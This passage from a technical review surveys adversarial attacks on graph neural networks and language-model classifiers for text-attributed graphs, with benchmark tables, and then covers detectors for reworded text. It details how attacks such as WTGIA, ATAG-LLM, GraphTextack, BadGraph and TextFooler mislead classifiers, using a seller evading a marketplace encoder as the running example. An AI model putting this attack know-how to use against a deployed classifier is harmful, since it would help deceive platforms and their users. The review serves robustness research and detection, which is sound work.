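as Ma and colleagues derive. With three neighbours, rewording one of them by 0.30 moves the mean by 0.10. A new neighbour on an unrelated subject might lie 1.1 from the mean, and would move it by about 0.28. A reworded text has to stay close to the original, whereas a new one can be about anything that looks plausible in its place.

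Early attacks that added nodes to a graph invented embeddings for them without checking whether any text could produce those embeddings. WTGIA, which Lei and colleagues published in 2024, starts from word counts instead. It selects the words that would do the most damage in a new node's text, then prompts a language model to write a text that includes them. To choose the words, the attacker has to train a substitute for the target model.

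Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Navigating the Black Box* that this dependence can limit an attack's success. They gave the attackers the correct labels of only a tenth of the test nodes to train a substitute model. Against a GCN on Books-History, a graph of Amazon history books linked by joint purchases or views, WTGIA succeeded on 20% of the targets after adding 20 nodes for each. On a smaller graph of fitness products, it succeeded on 10%.

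Their own attack, ATAG-LLM, doesn't query the target model at all. A language model writes several candidate texts that fit the general subject of the graph, and the attack picks the one least similar to the target and its most important neighbours. The similarity is

(1 − λ) cos(x_o, x_a) + λ Σ_i w_i cos(x_i, x_a)

where o is the target, a is the new node, w_i is the importance of neighbour i, and λ is 0.1. Networks of this type work well because linked nodes tend to be alike, a property called homophily, so an unlike neighbour misleads them. A neighbour that is too unlike the rest is easy to spot, which is why the text has to stay on the general subject.

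The table shows success rates against a GCN. Each new node has one link, which leads to the target in a direct attack and must lead to another node in an indirect attack. The comparison method has a language model write a text on the same subject without trying to make it unlike the target.

| Attack | Books-History, 5 new nodes | Books-History, 10 | Fitness, 5 | Fitness, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
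| ATAG-LLM, direct | 25.1% | 33.3% | 73.2% | 85.8% |
| Arbitrary text, direct | 25.6% | 30.9% | 32.9% | 37.4% |
| ATAG-LLM, indirect | 19.3% | 20.3% | 32.1% | 43.5% |
| Arbitrary text, indirect | 18.4% | 20.3% | 21.6% | 28.1% |

Choosing the text made little difference on Books-History, where new neighbours of any kind caused most of the damage. Lyu and colleagues suggest that because the texts there are longer, averaging 228 words compared with 22 for fitness products, the language model can produce text far from the target even without instructions. On the fitness graph, the chosen texts more than doubled the success rate. That graph also has only about half as many links per node, so each new neighbour has more influence.

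The indirect attacks show spread most clearly in these experiments, because they leave the target's text and its own links unchanged. On the fitness graph with five new nodes, ATAG-LLM's success rate fell from 73% to 32% when those nodes couldn't link to the target. We should expect a large fall, since a node two links away has half the influence of a direct neighbour in the worked example. Some of the remaining successes were probably against easy targets, because Lyu and colleagues chose a quarter of the targets from the nodes about which the model was least certain. Those targets alone could account for the 18% to 20% success rates on Books-History.

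### Text alone against text with links

Ma and colleagues measured how text attacks affect a whole system. They used poisoning attacks, in which the network trains on the altered graph. They first applied BERT-Attack and two attacks that work mainly on characters, HotFlip and VIPER, to the texts of five graphs, and trained two kinds of network on each. They report that text attacks typically reduce accuracy by less than 5%, and the loss was below five percentage points in 24 of the 30 combinations of attack, graph and network. VIPER, which replaces characters with look-alikes, caused the largest losses, 6.6 points on Cora and 8.1 on a sample of Amazon products. BERT-Attack, which replaces words, reduced accuracy by between 0.2 and 5.2 points.

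These small losses are consistent with Fan and colleagues' high success rates because the losses are averages over all nodes, and a network that trains on altered texts can adapt to them.

Ma and colleagues' attack, GraphTextack, adds nodes to a graph and chooses their links and content together. For each new node, it starts with 30 random candidates, then spends up to 50 rounds selecting the best and recombining and altering them. Each candidate's rating combines its PageRank, a measure of how central it is in the graph, with how much the target model's confidence changes for nodes within two links of it. The attacker measures that change by querying the model.

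GraphTextack picks a class for the new node and copies an embedding from an existing node of that class, without generating any text. A real attacker would have to find or write a text that produces such an embedding. Copying an existing listing would do that, but it would be easy to detect.

The table shows the accuracy of One-for-All, a graph system that uses language-model embeddings, before and after three attacks. When applied to all the texts, the text attack lowers accuracy more than the other two on each graph.

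| Graph | No attack | All texts changed | 1% new nodes | 5% new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.0% | 74.4% | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| WikiCS | 76.3% | 74.3% | 71.7% | 61.4% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 75.4% | 72.1% | 72.0% | 66.6% |
| Amazon products (sample) | 83.5% | 75.5% | 79.0% | 69.1% |

On Cora, adding about 27 new papers did as much damage as altering the text of all 2,708 existing ones. Adding five times as many new papers lowered accuracy by 19 points, a relative drop of 23%.

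How much of this comes from the content of the new nodes is less clear. Ma and colleagues also tested a version of Nettack, an older attack, that copies existing nodes at random and optimises only their links. With 5% new nodes, it came within 1.4 points of GraphTextack on all four graphs in the table. At 1% GraphTextack led by 1.1 to 2.8 points. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from well-placed links. The paper's formal argument for combining the two doesn't settle the matter either. It approximates the loss of accuracy as

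L_E d_E + L_X d_X + γ d_E d_X

where d_E and d_X are the sizes of the changes to links and features, and L_E and L_X are the network's sensitivities to them. The last term makes a combined attack stronger than the sum of its parts, but only because the argument assumes from the start that γ is positive.

### BadGraph and the 76.3% drop

The BadGraph attack, from *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), provides better evidence that text and links reinforce each other. It uses a language model to push a node's text and links towards the same wrong class. For each target node, the attack first finds a few very dissimilar nodes, and the language model picks the least related one. The attack links the target to this node and removes the link to the target's most closely related neighbour. The language model then rewrites the target's title around a keyword from the dissimilar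 node's class, keeping some of the original words. The attacker never queries the model under attack.

BadGraph's rewriting is meant to change the subject of a text, so it isn't a wording change in the sense used here. If a paper on separating mixed signals gets a title about genetic programming, a classifier that assigns it to genetic programming has classified the title correctly. BadGraph's success rates therefore measure how far a false description can mislead a system, and they are not comparable with those of attacks that try to preserve the meaning.

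The abstract reports a performance drop of up to 76.3%. This is the relative drop in accuracy for DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, not for a graph neural network. DeepSeek-V3 classified Cora papers from their titles and a description of their neighbourhood, without an embedding or any training for the task. Its accuracy on the target papers fell from 71.85% to 17.03%. The rewritten titles alone lowered it to 25.55%, a relative drop of 64%.

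The table separates the effects of text and links. The rows for graph networks average results from several networks using Sentence-BERT embeddings. All figures are accuracy on the attacked nodes only.

| Graph and model | No attack | Text only | Links only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, graph networks | 86.7% | 77.0% | 77.0% | 51.1% |
| ogbn-arxiv, graph networks | 68.6% | 66.0% | 62.1% | 54.6% |
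| Amazon products, graph networks | 87.2% | 85.1% | 81.4% | 74.0% |
| Cora, DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9% | 25.6% | 67.0% | 17.0% |
| ogbn-arxiv, DeepSeek-V3 | 64.6% | 44.3% | 55.6% | 22.9% |
| Amazon products, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.1% | 60.2% | 75.2% | 55.8% |

The largest relative drop in the table for the graph networks is 41%. The text-only attack, which rewrites titles to suggest the wrong subject, causes a drop of only 11% on Cora and less than 4% on the other two graphs. The same titles caused a far larger drop for DeepSeek-V3, presumably because it relies mainly on the text, whereas the graph networks average the false title with the true ones around it.

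The rewritten titles lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy more than the GCN's on all three datasets: by 22 points against 7 on Cora, 7.9 against 0.4 on ogbn-arxiv, and 6.4 against 0.9 on the Amazon products. GraphSAGE, in its usual form, gives a node's own vector separate weights instead of averaging it with those of the neighbours. It can therefore rely more on the node's own text, so the neighbours dilute false text less.

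Changing both the text and the links lowered the graph networks' accuracy by more than the sum of the two separate losses. On Cora, either change alone lowered accuracy by almost 10 points, while both together lowered it by about 36. A node's margin, its distance from the decision boundary, could explain this. If a node lies 0.10 from the boundary and each change moves it 0.06 closer, neither change alone flips the prediction, but both together do. This requires both changes to move the node towards the same boundary. Chen and colleagues tested this by making the text suggest one wrong class while the new link led to another. Average accuracy across five networks on Cora then fell only to about 69%, compared with 50% when the text and link pointed to the same class.

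## Whether language-model features make graph models more or less robust

The attacks in the previous section mostly targeted graph systems that already used language-model embeddings, so they don't show whether older, shallow features would have done better. Three benchmarks compare the two, and in most of their tests, systems with language-model features classify more items correctly under attack. But much of that lead exists before the attack, and these systems can do worse than those with shallow features when the attacker tailors the edits to the encoder they use.

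### Word edits with full access

The oldest of the three benchmarks dates from July 2024, so its language models are well behind current ones. In *Learning on Graphs with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled 200 nodes from each of six text-attributed graphs and altered their texts with SemAttack, the word-replacement method described earlier, giving the attacker full access to the system. Four of the graphs contain research papers, WikiCS contains Wikipedia articles on computer science, and History contains Amazon listings for history books.

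Each set of features fed two downstream models, a GCN and a plain neural classifier that uses only the node's own embedding. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate for the plain classifier, then for the GCN.

| Features | Cora | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv | WikiCS | History | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 62% / 9% | 41% / 9% | 73% / 15% | 68% / 4% | 75% / 18% | 69% / 19% |
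| Sentence-BERT | 73% / 15% | 45% / 9% | 83% / 11% | 62% / 9% | 77% / 13% | 66% / 17% |
| E5 | 65% / 11% | 36% / 9% | 82% / 15% | 66% / 7% | 62% / 7% | 57% / 15% |
| LLaMA | 56% / 13% | 20% / 5% | 68% / 6% | 22% / 4% | 65% / 16% | 47% / 14% |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 40% / 4% | 17% / 3% | 68% / 6% | 30% / 3% | 57% / 7% | 38% / 7% |

The downstream model mattered more than the features. The attack succeeded on at most 19% of nodes with the GCN and up to 83% with the plain classifier. This is the dilution described in the previous section. Guo and colleagues found another sign of it on WikiCS, where flipped nodes tended to have fewer links. Short texts were also easier targets. On History, with fine-tuned LLaMA and a GCN, the flipped texts averaged 73 words and the others 140.

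Whether language-model features are more robust than bag-of-words depends partly on the language model. With the plain classifier, Sentence-BERT was more vulnerable than bag-of-words on Cora, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, and slightly more on History, where the difference is well within the variation between runs. Guo and colleagues suggest that bag-of-words filters out many of the replacement words because they are too rare to be in its vocabulary, as happened with the seller's "flask" in the first section. LLaMA was more robust than bag-of-words on all six graphs with the plain classifier, and fine-tuned LLaMA was more robust with both downstream models.

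Success rates also don't account for accuracy before the attack. On Cora, the plain classifier correctly classified 56% of the papers with bag-of-words features and 71% with Sentence-BERT. If the success rates for the 200 nodes held for the whole graph, accuracy after the attack would be about 21% with bag-of-words and 19% with Sentence-BERT, so Sentence-BERT would lose its lead but be only slightly less accurate.

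The bag-of-words results also call for caution because SemAttack finds its edits by shifting word vectors, and word counts have no such vectors. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether Guo and colleagues searched for new edits for each kind of feature. If they found the edits on a language model and reused them, the test was easier for bag-of-words features.

### Altered training texts

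Ma, Wang and Yan tested poisoning instead. They altered the texts of the training nodes, using DeepWordBug for characters, BERT-Attack for words and MAYA for whole sentences. They tested 24 systems, each combining one of eight ways of producing language-model features with one of three graph networks. Their graphs were Cora, PubMed, the sample of Amazon products and Tape-arxiv23, a collection of computer science papers from 2023 onwards.

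They conclude that language-model features are more robust than shallow ones, and that text attacks are much weaker than attacks on links. Their results for MAYA, the most damaging of the three text attacks, only partly support the first conclusion. Those results allow 96 comparisons between a language-model system and the shallow system with the same network and graph. The language-model system was more accurate under attack in 91 of them but lost a larger share of its accuracy in 28.

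Twenty of those 28 cases are on PubMed. With a GCN, six of the eight language-model encoders had a larger relative drop there than the shallow features did. E5-Large, a Microsoft encoder with 300 million parameters, fell from about 93.1% to 88.7%, a relative drop of 4.65%. The shallow features fell from 86.2% to 85.5%, a relative drop of 0.78%. E5-Large was more sensitive, but an operator would still choose it because it remained three points ahead.

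The shallow features for PubMed are TF-IDF weights for only 500 words, so many replacement words probably had no effect on them. Fine-tuning may also have contributed. The three encoders that lost the most on PubMed with any network, E5-Large, SimTeG and ModernBERT, were all fine-tuned on the task. If fine-tuning used the altered texts, the attack affected the encoder as well as the graph network. LLaMA and two other large encoders without fine-tuning never lost more than 3% on this graph. But TAPE, which also fine-tunes its encoder, lost at most 2.4%, so this explanation is uncertain.

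Tape-arxiv23 shows the opposite pattern. With a GCN, the shallow features, which come from fixed word vectors, lost 7.9%, while the language-model features lost between 0.2% and 6.2%. Ma, Wang and Yan included this graph because language models may have seen the papers and categories of the older graphs during training. The advantage on newer papers makes memorised answers a less likely explanation for the results, but doesn't rule them out, since at least two of the encoders date from 2024 and could have seen papers from 2023.

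The conclusion about links depends partly on unequal budgets. The text attacks could alter only the training nodes, which make up a tenth of each graph, or about 270 of the 2,708 papers in Cora. The strongest version of Mettack, a link attack, changed a fifth of all links, or about 1,090 of Cora's 5,429. It caused a relative drop of up to 15.5% with shallow features, compared with 7.9% for the text attacks. Link attacks may well be more damaging, but the unequal budgets inflate the difference.

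Text edits did more damage when the links had already changed. The table shows GCN accuracy on PubMed under Mettack alone and under Mettack combined with each text attack.

| Features | Mettack alone | With character edits | With word edits | With sentence edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 74.1% | 73.9% | 73.0% | 73.4% |
| TAPE | 84.9% | 84.6% | 82.5% | 81.2% |
| E5-Large | 84.7% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 77.1% |

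After Mettack had altered the links, sentence edits lowered E5-Large's accuracy by another 7.6 points, compared with 4.3 points when the links were intact. Together, the two attacks reduced accuracy by 17% for E5-Large and 15% for the shallow features, relative to their accuracy without any attack. E5-Large's lead over the shallow features shrank from 10.6 points under Mettack alone to 3.7 under both attacks. Adding character edits to a link attack changed accuracy by less than one point in every test, across three link attacks, four graphs and three kinds of features.

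### Attacks prepared for one kind of feature

Ma, Wang and Yan's attacker knew the texts and links but not which encoder the system used. The edits therefore had to work on an unfamiliar encoder, which probably explains much of why they had so little effect. The evidence for this is in an appendix to *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, where Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain why they left word-level attacks out of their main tests.

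They ran TextFooler, the synonym attack from the section on text classifiers, against a GCN with embeddings from MiniLM, a small language model. They then tested GCNs that used other features on the altered texts. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

| Graph | MiniLM, the attacker's encoder | RoBERTa | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.4% → 57.3% | 87.8% → 87.4% | 86.0% → 85.3% |
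| CiteSeer | 75.8% → 50.8% | 75.6% → 75.2% | 73.9% → 73.0% |
| PubMed | 89.3% → 63.3% | 88.8% → 86.4% | 86.8% → 86.1% |
| Reddit | 67.0% → 53.8% | 67.8% → 66.4% | 60.2% → 60.5% |
| History | 84.6% → 84.5% | 85.0% → 85.0% | 82.0% → 81.8% |

The edits greatly reduced accuracy on three of the graphs when the system used the same encoder as the attacker, and had almost no effect otherwise. The perturbation rate was 0.4, which seems to mean that the attack altered 40% of the test texts. If every altered text had caused an error and nothing else had changed, accuracy on Cora would have fallen to about 52%. It fell almost that far, to 57%, even though the GCN averages each paper with its neighbours. Some of the errors may have occurred in papers whose neighbours had altered texts. Accuracy on History hardly changed, perhaps because its books have about 17 neighbours on average, compared with four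 for a Cora paper.

Lei and colleagues have a sound reason to exclude such attacks from a comparison of models: when an attack barely works, the models rank mostly as they do without it. The same reasoning applies to Ma, Wang and Yan's 91 favourable comparisons, many of which reflect higher accuracy before any attack.

But the exclusion also removes the case closest to our seller's, since the seller may have a copy of the marketplace's public encoder. The edits against MiniLM also worked well against other downstream models that used MiniLM. On Cora, they reduced the accuracy of eight other graph networks from 83–88% to 50–76%. An attacker who knows the encoder may not need to know the rest of the system, but would still need enough labels and links to train a substitute network.

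Bag-of-words appears robust in the table because no attack had targeted it directly. It is less robust than language-model features against WTGIA, which adds nodes with chosen words, because WTGIA selects those words using word counts. At the lower of two budgets, WTGIA reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 86.0% to 59.3% with bag-of-words, but only from 86.4% to 83.5% with MiniLM and from 87.8% to 85.4% with RoBERTa.

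Attacks on links depend on the features too, since the attacker uses them to choose which links to change. Lei and colleagues tested this with a GCN on Cora. When they chose the changes using bag-of-words, the GCN's accuracy was 66.1% on bag-of-words and 72.4% on MiniLM. When they chose the changes using MiniLM, its accuracy was 70.1% on bag-of-words and 63.0% on MiniLM. A benchmark that prepares all its attacks on shallow features therefore tends to make language-model features look robust.

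The same problem affects a result for InstructGLM, a fine-tuned LLaMA model that takes a description of the graph as input and predicts the class itself. On Cora, Guo and colleagues report that altered texts misled it in 1.2% of cases, compared with 10.2% for a GCN. But they prepared the edits against a GCN with Sentence-BERT embeddings, so InstructGLM was tested only on edits designed for another model.

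### Separated classes as an explanation

Guo and colleagues and Ma, Wang and Yan both explain robustness by how well the features separate the classes. They measure this with the Davies-Bouldin index (DBI). For K classes,

DBI = (1/K) Σ_i max_{j≠i} (s_i + s_j) / d_ij

where s_i is the average distance of class i's embeddings from their centre, and d_ij is the distance between the centres of classes i and j. Lower values mean better separation. If two classes each have an average spread of 0.3 and their centres lie 0.1 apart, the index is 6. If the centres lie 1.0 apart, it is 0.6. On PubMed, Ma, Wang and Yan report 8.29 for the shallow features, 5.4 to 5.6 for three large encoders without fine-tuning and 0.63 for fine-tuned E5-Large.

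Separation plausibly helps, because texts in well-separated classes tend to lie farther from the decision boundary. The evidence on link attacks is mostly consistent with this. The table combines Guo and colleagues' results for a GCN on Cora. The third column gives the relative drop in accuracy after an attacker made link changes equal in number to 25% of the original links, and the last column gives the success rate of the word edits.

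| Features | DBI | Loss from changed links | Success of word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 9.34 | 22.6% | 9.3% |
| E5 | 5.92 | 16.0% | 10.5% |
| LLaMA | 4.88 | 10.4% | 12.6% |
| Sentence-BERT | 4.47 | 12.0% | 14.8% |

Features with better separation had smaller losses from changed links, apart from a small reversal among those with the weakest separation, but word edits succeeded against them more often. Separation is therefore not enough to prevent text attacks, though four kinds of features and differences of a few points are too little evidence to show that it makes such attacks easier. A network can still use a node's own embedding, if it is informative, when links are changed, but changing the text alters that embedding.

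E5-Large on PubMed is a second counterexample. Its classes were the second-best separated of the nine feature sets, yet with a GCN it lost more to sentence edits than any other set.

The index leaves out displacement, which is half of the flip condition from the second section. Suppose fine-tuning stretches the embedding space tenfold along the direction that separates two classes. A margin of 0.05 becomes 0.5, but an edit that moved the text by 0.063 in that direction now moves it by 0.63, so the same edits flip the same predictions. The index still improves, because the spread in all other directions stays the same. It is also an average over each class, so it can look excellent even when the seller's page lies close to the boundary.

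The result also depends on where one measures separation. Guo and colleagues compared five kinds of features on Cora. LLaMA features had the worst DBI after the GCN had processed them, but the GCN lost the least performance with them when links changed.

Guo and colleagues also conclude that language-model features help more as more links change. On Cora, they report that four of seven language-model feature sets lose less accuracy than bag-of-words when 5% of links are changed, and that all seven do at 25%. But the 3.1% loss they give for bag-of-words at 5% appears to be a misprint, because the accuracies they report fall from 78.5% to 73.7%, a relative loss of 6.1%. With the corrected figure, six of the seven feature sets already lose less than bag-of-words at 5%, so Cora is weak evidence that the advantage grows.

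### The trade-off between text and links

Lei and colleagues' main text attack replaces whole texts rather than editing words. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites a node's text so that it no longer fits the node's class or, where possible, the classes of its neighbours. As with BadGraph, a classifier that follows the new text has understood it correctly. The test therefore measures how much a system relies on a node's own text when the node's neighbours contradict that text, rather than how sensitive the system is to small changes of wording.

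A simple model shows why it is hard to resist both false text and false links. Suppose the network scores a node as

s = α a + (1 − α) b

where a is the score of its own text, b is the average score of its neighbours, and a positive score gives the right class. True texts score 0.10 and false ones −0.10. If α = 0.25, a false text leaves the node with a score of 0.05, so its prediction survives. But if an attacker replaces all its links with misleading ones, the score falls to −0.05. If α = 0.75, the results are reversed. No fixed α protects the node against both attacks.

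Lei and colleagues found this pattern across ten graphs of papers, web pages, social media users and products. The GCN and a related network, GAT, were robust to replaced texts but vulnerable to changed links. Networks built to resist changed links, such as GNNGuard, did worse when texts were replaced. GNNGuard ignores links between nodes with dissimilar embeddings. When a node's own text is false, its true neighbours look dissimilar, so GNNGuard can discard the information that would have corrected the error.

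Language models that read the graph as text were the clearest case. SFT-neighbor is Mistral-7B fine-tuned to predict a node's class from its own text and the texts of up to six neighbours. The table shows its accuracy when attackers changed 20% of the links or replaced 40% of the test texts. The last column is 60% of the accuracy without an attack, which is what would remain if the model misclassified every node whose text was replaced and its other predictions stayed the same.

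| Graph | No attack | Links changed | Texts replaced | 60% of accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.3% | 82.4% | 75.7% | 53.0% |
| CiteSeer | 76.2% | 71.5% | 43.8% | 45.7% |
| PubMed | 95.1% | 94.7% | 72.3% | 57.0% |
| WikiCS | 87.8% | 86.0% | 51.5% | 52.7% |
| History | 86.8% | 86.0% | 64.8% | 52.1% |

On CiteSeer and WikiCS, SFT-neighbor seems to have followed nearly every false text. It did much better on Cora, where it evidently relied more on the neighbours.

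Even the choice of neighbours affects the trade-off between robustness to text attacks and robustness to link attacks. SFT-neighbor uses the neighbours with the most links. When Lei and colleagues used randomly chosen neighbours instead, accuracy on Cora rose from 75.7% to 78.6% under the text attack but fell from 82.4% to 79.1% under the link attack.

The trade-off also depends on the graph. PubMed abstracts usually reveal the class by themselves, so changing links hardly hurts a model that uses the text well. For Amazon's photo and computer products, neighbours add much more information, so changed links do more harm. Instead of using a fixed balance between text and links, a system can also try to detect whether the text or the links are false, as Lei and colleagues' SFT-auto does.

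### Why targeted attacks succeed more often

Fan and colleagues' IMDGA attack flipped the predictions for 95% of its targets on the Cora graph, but Ma, Wang and Yan found that altered texts changed accuracy on the same graph by about 1% at most. Both studies used GCNs with language-model features. The table compares the main tests on Cora.

| Test | Texts altered | Attacker's access | Timing | Result with a GCN |
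|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, IMDGA | About 270 targets, plus links if text failed | Queries to the system | Evasion | 95% success |
| Guo and colleagues, SemAttack | 200 random nodes | Full | Evasion | 4% to 15% success |
| Lei and colleagues, TextFooler, same encoder | Apparently 40% of test texts | Encoder and a GCN | Evasion | Accuracy 86% → 57% |
| Lei and colleagues, TextFooler, other language model | The same texts | Neither encoder nor system | Evasion | Accuracy 88% → 87% |
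| Ma, Wang and Yan, MAYA | Training texts, a tenth of the graph | Texts, links and some labels | Poisoning | Relative drop of −1.0% to 1.2% |

Part of the gap comes from the two different measures of damage. Word edits against Sentence-BERT succeeded 14.8% of the time in Guo and colleagues' test, and at that rate, altering a tenth of the texts would cause a relative drop of only about 1.5%. Attackers who choose their targets can also pick short texts with few links, which are easier to flip than a random sample.

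The attacker's access explains a larger part, as the two TextFooler rows show. They use the same edited texts and differ only in the encoder. An attacker who can query the system, as in IMDGA, can discard edits that don't work, but one who transfers edits from another encoder can't test them on the target.

Poisoning gives the system two further advantages. The items it has to classify keep their original texts, so altered texts can affect them only through training and links, and the network can learn to rely less on unreliable text. Lei and colleagues replaced 80% of the training texts on CiteSeer with false ones, and most graph networks lost only 5% to 10% of their accuracy. SFT-neighbor, which learns mainly from the texts, lost 25%.

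Attacks succeed more often when they change links as well as text, but this can't explain the whole difference, because IMDGA's text-only success rate of 66% is far above SemAttack's 4% to 15% in Guo and colleagues' test. Success also depends on how tightly the edits are limited. With the same kind of encoder and network, SemAttack's success rate was 15% in that test but only 4% under Fan and colleagues' limit on how far the embedding can move.

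The comparison also depends on the measure. Language-model features usually give higher accuracy under attack, while TF-IDF features often show a smaller relative drop on PubMed. The TextFooler test on the matching encoder is closer than either comparison to the case of a seller with a copy of the encoder, though the attacker in that test also had a trained graph network to search against.

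## Why reworded text is harder to detect than character noise

If a marketplace could recognise manipulated text before encoding it, the robustness of its encoder would matter much less. Character noise is fairly easy to recognise because software can find damaged or disguised characters without any model of what the text means. Fluent rewording is harder to recognise because it leaves no such characters, and honest sellers also reword their pages all the time.

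### Four edits and five checks

Here are four edited versions of the seller's sentence from earlier, "Steel water bottle, keeps drinks cold for a day". The first has a typo, "botlte". The second looks identical to the original, but the "o" in "bottle" is a Cyrillic letter with a different character code. The third replaces "bottle" with "flask". The fourth is a paraphrase, "Drinks stay cold for 24 hours in this steel water bottle".

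The table lists what we should expect from five checks a marketplace could run. The entries are predictions based on how the checks work, not measurements.

| Check | Typing error | Look-alike letter | Synonym | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and character normalisation | Unknown word | Cyrillic letter in a Latin word | Nothing | Nothing |
| Token fragmentation | One word splits into several tokens | One word splits into several tokens | Little or nothing | Nothing |
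| Perplexity | Sharp rise | Sharp rise | Small change | Small change either way |
| Embedding similarity to the original | Varies, sometimes low | Varies, sometimes low | Usually high | Usually high |
| Human reader | Notices the error, understands the text | Notices nothing | Notices nothing odd | Notices nothing odd |

A spelling check compares each word with a dictionary. Character normalisation converts look-alike letters to a standard form and removes invisible characters. Both work on character codes alone, without using the meaning of words. If "flask" replaces "bottle", the change passes because "flask" is a correctly spelled word. A typing error that produces another real word passes for the same reason.

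Encoders split unfamiliar strings into smaller pieces. A misspelling such as "botlte" may become three or four tokens, so an unusually high number of tokens per word is suspicious. Brand names and model numbers also split into many tokens, which makes this signal less reliable for marketplace listings than for newspaper articles.

Perplexity depends on the probability p_i that a language model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

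perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p_i )

If a typing error makes one token in a ten-token text 1,000 times less probable and leaves the others unchanged, perplexity about doubles, because 1000^(1/10) is about 2. A synonym that is five times less probable than the original word raises it by only 17%. In a 100-token text, the same two edits raise perplexity by 7% and less than 2%. Honest product pages probably differ in perplexity by far more than that, and a paraphrase can lower perplexity if the original was clumsy.

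To check embedding similarity, the marketplace needs the original text, which doesn't exist for a new listing. Even with an original, the check is bad at detecting reworded text, because a few synonyms can flip a prediction while barely changing the embedding. The tests of LEAF showed that a single well-chosen character edit can change the embedding much more, so the check is more likely to catch character noise.

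Human readers are good at noticing typing errors but not disguised characters. *Modeling the Attack* (2025), a study of detectors for AI-written text, describes look-alike letters and invisible characters as edits that readers often can't perceive but that can disrupt tokenisation. Software that lists the character codes finds both kinds of edit immediately. It can't delete every invisible character, because some scripts and emoji need them, but it can flag one in the middle of an English word. Neither readers nor this software detect the seller's synonym and paraphrase.

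### Three of the checks applied to IMDGA

Fan and colleagues compared IMDGA with three text attacks on perplexity, similarity and human judgement. The table gives the averages for Cora. They computed perplexity with GPT-2, an early language model, and similarity as the cosine between BERT embeddings of the text before and after the edit. Three trained students rated the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which attack had produced them.

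| Attack | Perplexity | Similarity | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 638 | 0.917 | 3.25 |
| TextHoaxer | 619 | 0.914 | 3.29 |
| SemAttack | 498 | 0.954 | 3.49 |
| IMDGA | 197 | 0.955 | 3.57 |

IMDGA's texts have much lower perplexity than the others, as we would expect, since its replacement words come from a language model. On Citeseer, however, its perplexity is only slightly lower than SemAttack's (186 versus 210).

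The table has no row for unedited papers, so we can't tell whether a perplexity of 197 would stand out. If ordinary Cora texts typically score 60, a filter could catch many of IMDGA's edits, but if they score 180, it would have little basis for telling edited texts from ordinary ones. The similarity column is also less informative than it looks, because Fan and colleagues applied matching similarity limits to all the attacks. The students rated coherence, fluency and grammar, but not whether the edits preserved the meaning, so replacing "cold" with "hot" in the seller's sentence would not lower their ratings.

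The table also doesn't compare rewording with character noise, because all four attacks mainly replace words. SemAttack can also use misspellings, but Fan and colleagues don't report those edits separately.

### Rare words and unusual embeddings

Purpose-built detectors do better than general checks such as perplexity. An early one relies on attack algorithms' tendency to pick rare words. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) examined PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet. Judging by the paper's averages, the words PWWS replaced in IMDb film reviews typically occurred about 1,000 times in the training texts, and the replacements about 80 times.

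One detector replaces each rare word with a more common word of similar meaning. It flags the text if the classifier's confidence in its prediction then drops by more than a set amount. The detector caught 76% of the successful PWWS attacks on IMDb reviews while flagging 9% of unaltered reviews. On SST-2, whose sentences are much shorter, it caught 66% of the successful attacks and flagged 11% of unaltered sentences.

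An attacker can avoid rare words, but this weakens the attack. When Mozes and colleagues allowed only replacements as common as the original words, the attacks became considerably less effective because there were fewer candidates to choose from.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, used the embedding instead of the words. They modelled the embeddings of each class as a cloud with centre μ and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. A text with embedding z is suspicious if

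(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

is large for the class that the classifier predicts. This is the squared distance from the centre, measured relative to the spread of the class in that direction. To get a reliable estimate of Σ, the method first reduces the embedding to 100 dimensions and ignores outliers among the training texts.

The detector can work because most attack algorithms stop as soon as the prediction flips, which leaves the embedding just across the boundary, far from the centre of its new class. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 97% of TextFooler's attacks on a BERT classifier of IMDb reviews. On SST-2, it caught only 66% of TextFooler's attacks and 48% of attacks by BAE, which uses BERT to propose words. The median IMDb review has 161 words and the median SST-2 sentence has 16, so the SST-2 results are probably a better guide to product titles.

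Yoo and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and kept editing after the prediction had flipped, to make the model more confident in the wrong class. For TextFooler on IMDb, the detector's AUC for telling attacked texts from normal ones fell from 97.7% to 94.7%. The AUC of a perplexity check rose from 76.9% to 79.0%, because the extra edits made the texts less natural. Evading one detector can therefore make an edit more visible to another, although the gain here was small and perplexity remained by far the weaker check.

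### Detectors built on language models

More recent detectors use language models to find words that don't fit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, hide one word at a time and let a model such as BERT fill the gap with its k most probable words. They then count how often the classifier's label changes. For a text of n words, the score is

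S = (number of filled-in texts with a different label) / (n · k)

If each word in the seller's nine-word sentence has three candidate replacements, and 9 of the 27 resulting texts get a different label, S is 0.33. A normal text should usually keep its label because none of its words was chosen to change that label. A faster version of the method uses the classifier's gradients to skip words that matter little.

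*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to recognise which words in a text another model has replaced. Finding an attacker's substitutions is a similar task, so *RTD-Guard* uses ELECTRA without further training. It runs the classifier on the text before and after hiding the five most suspicious tokens, and flags the text if confidence in the original prediction changes by more than about 0.3.

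The table shows the share of successful attacks that each method detected at a 10% false-alarm rate on AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on grammar and similarity.

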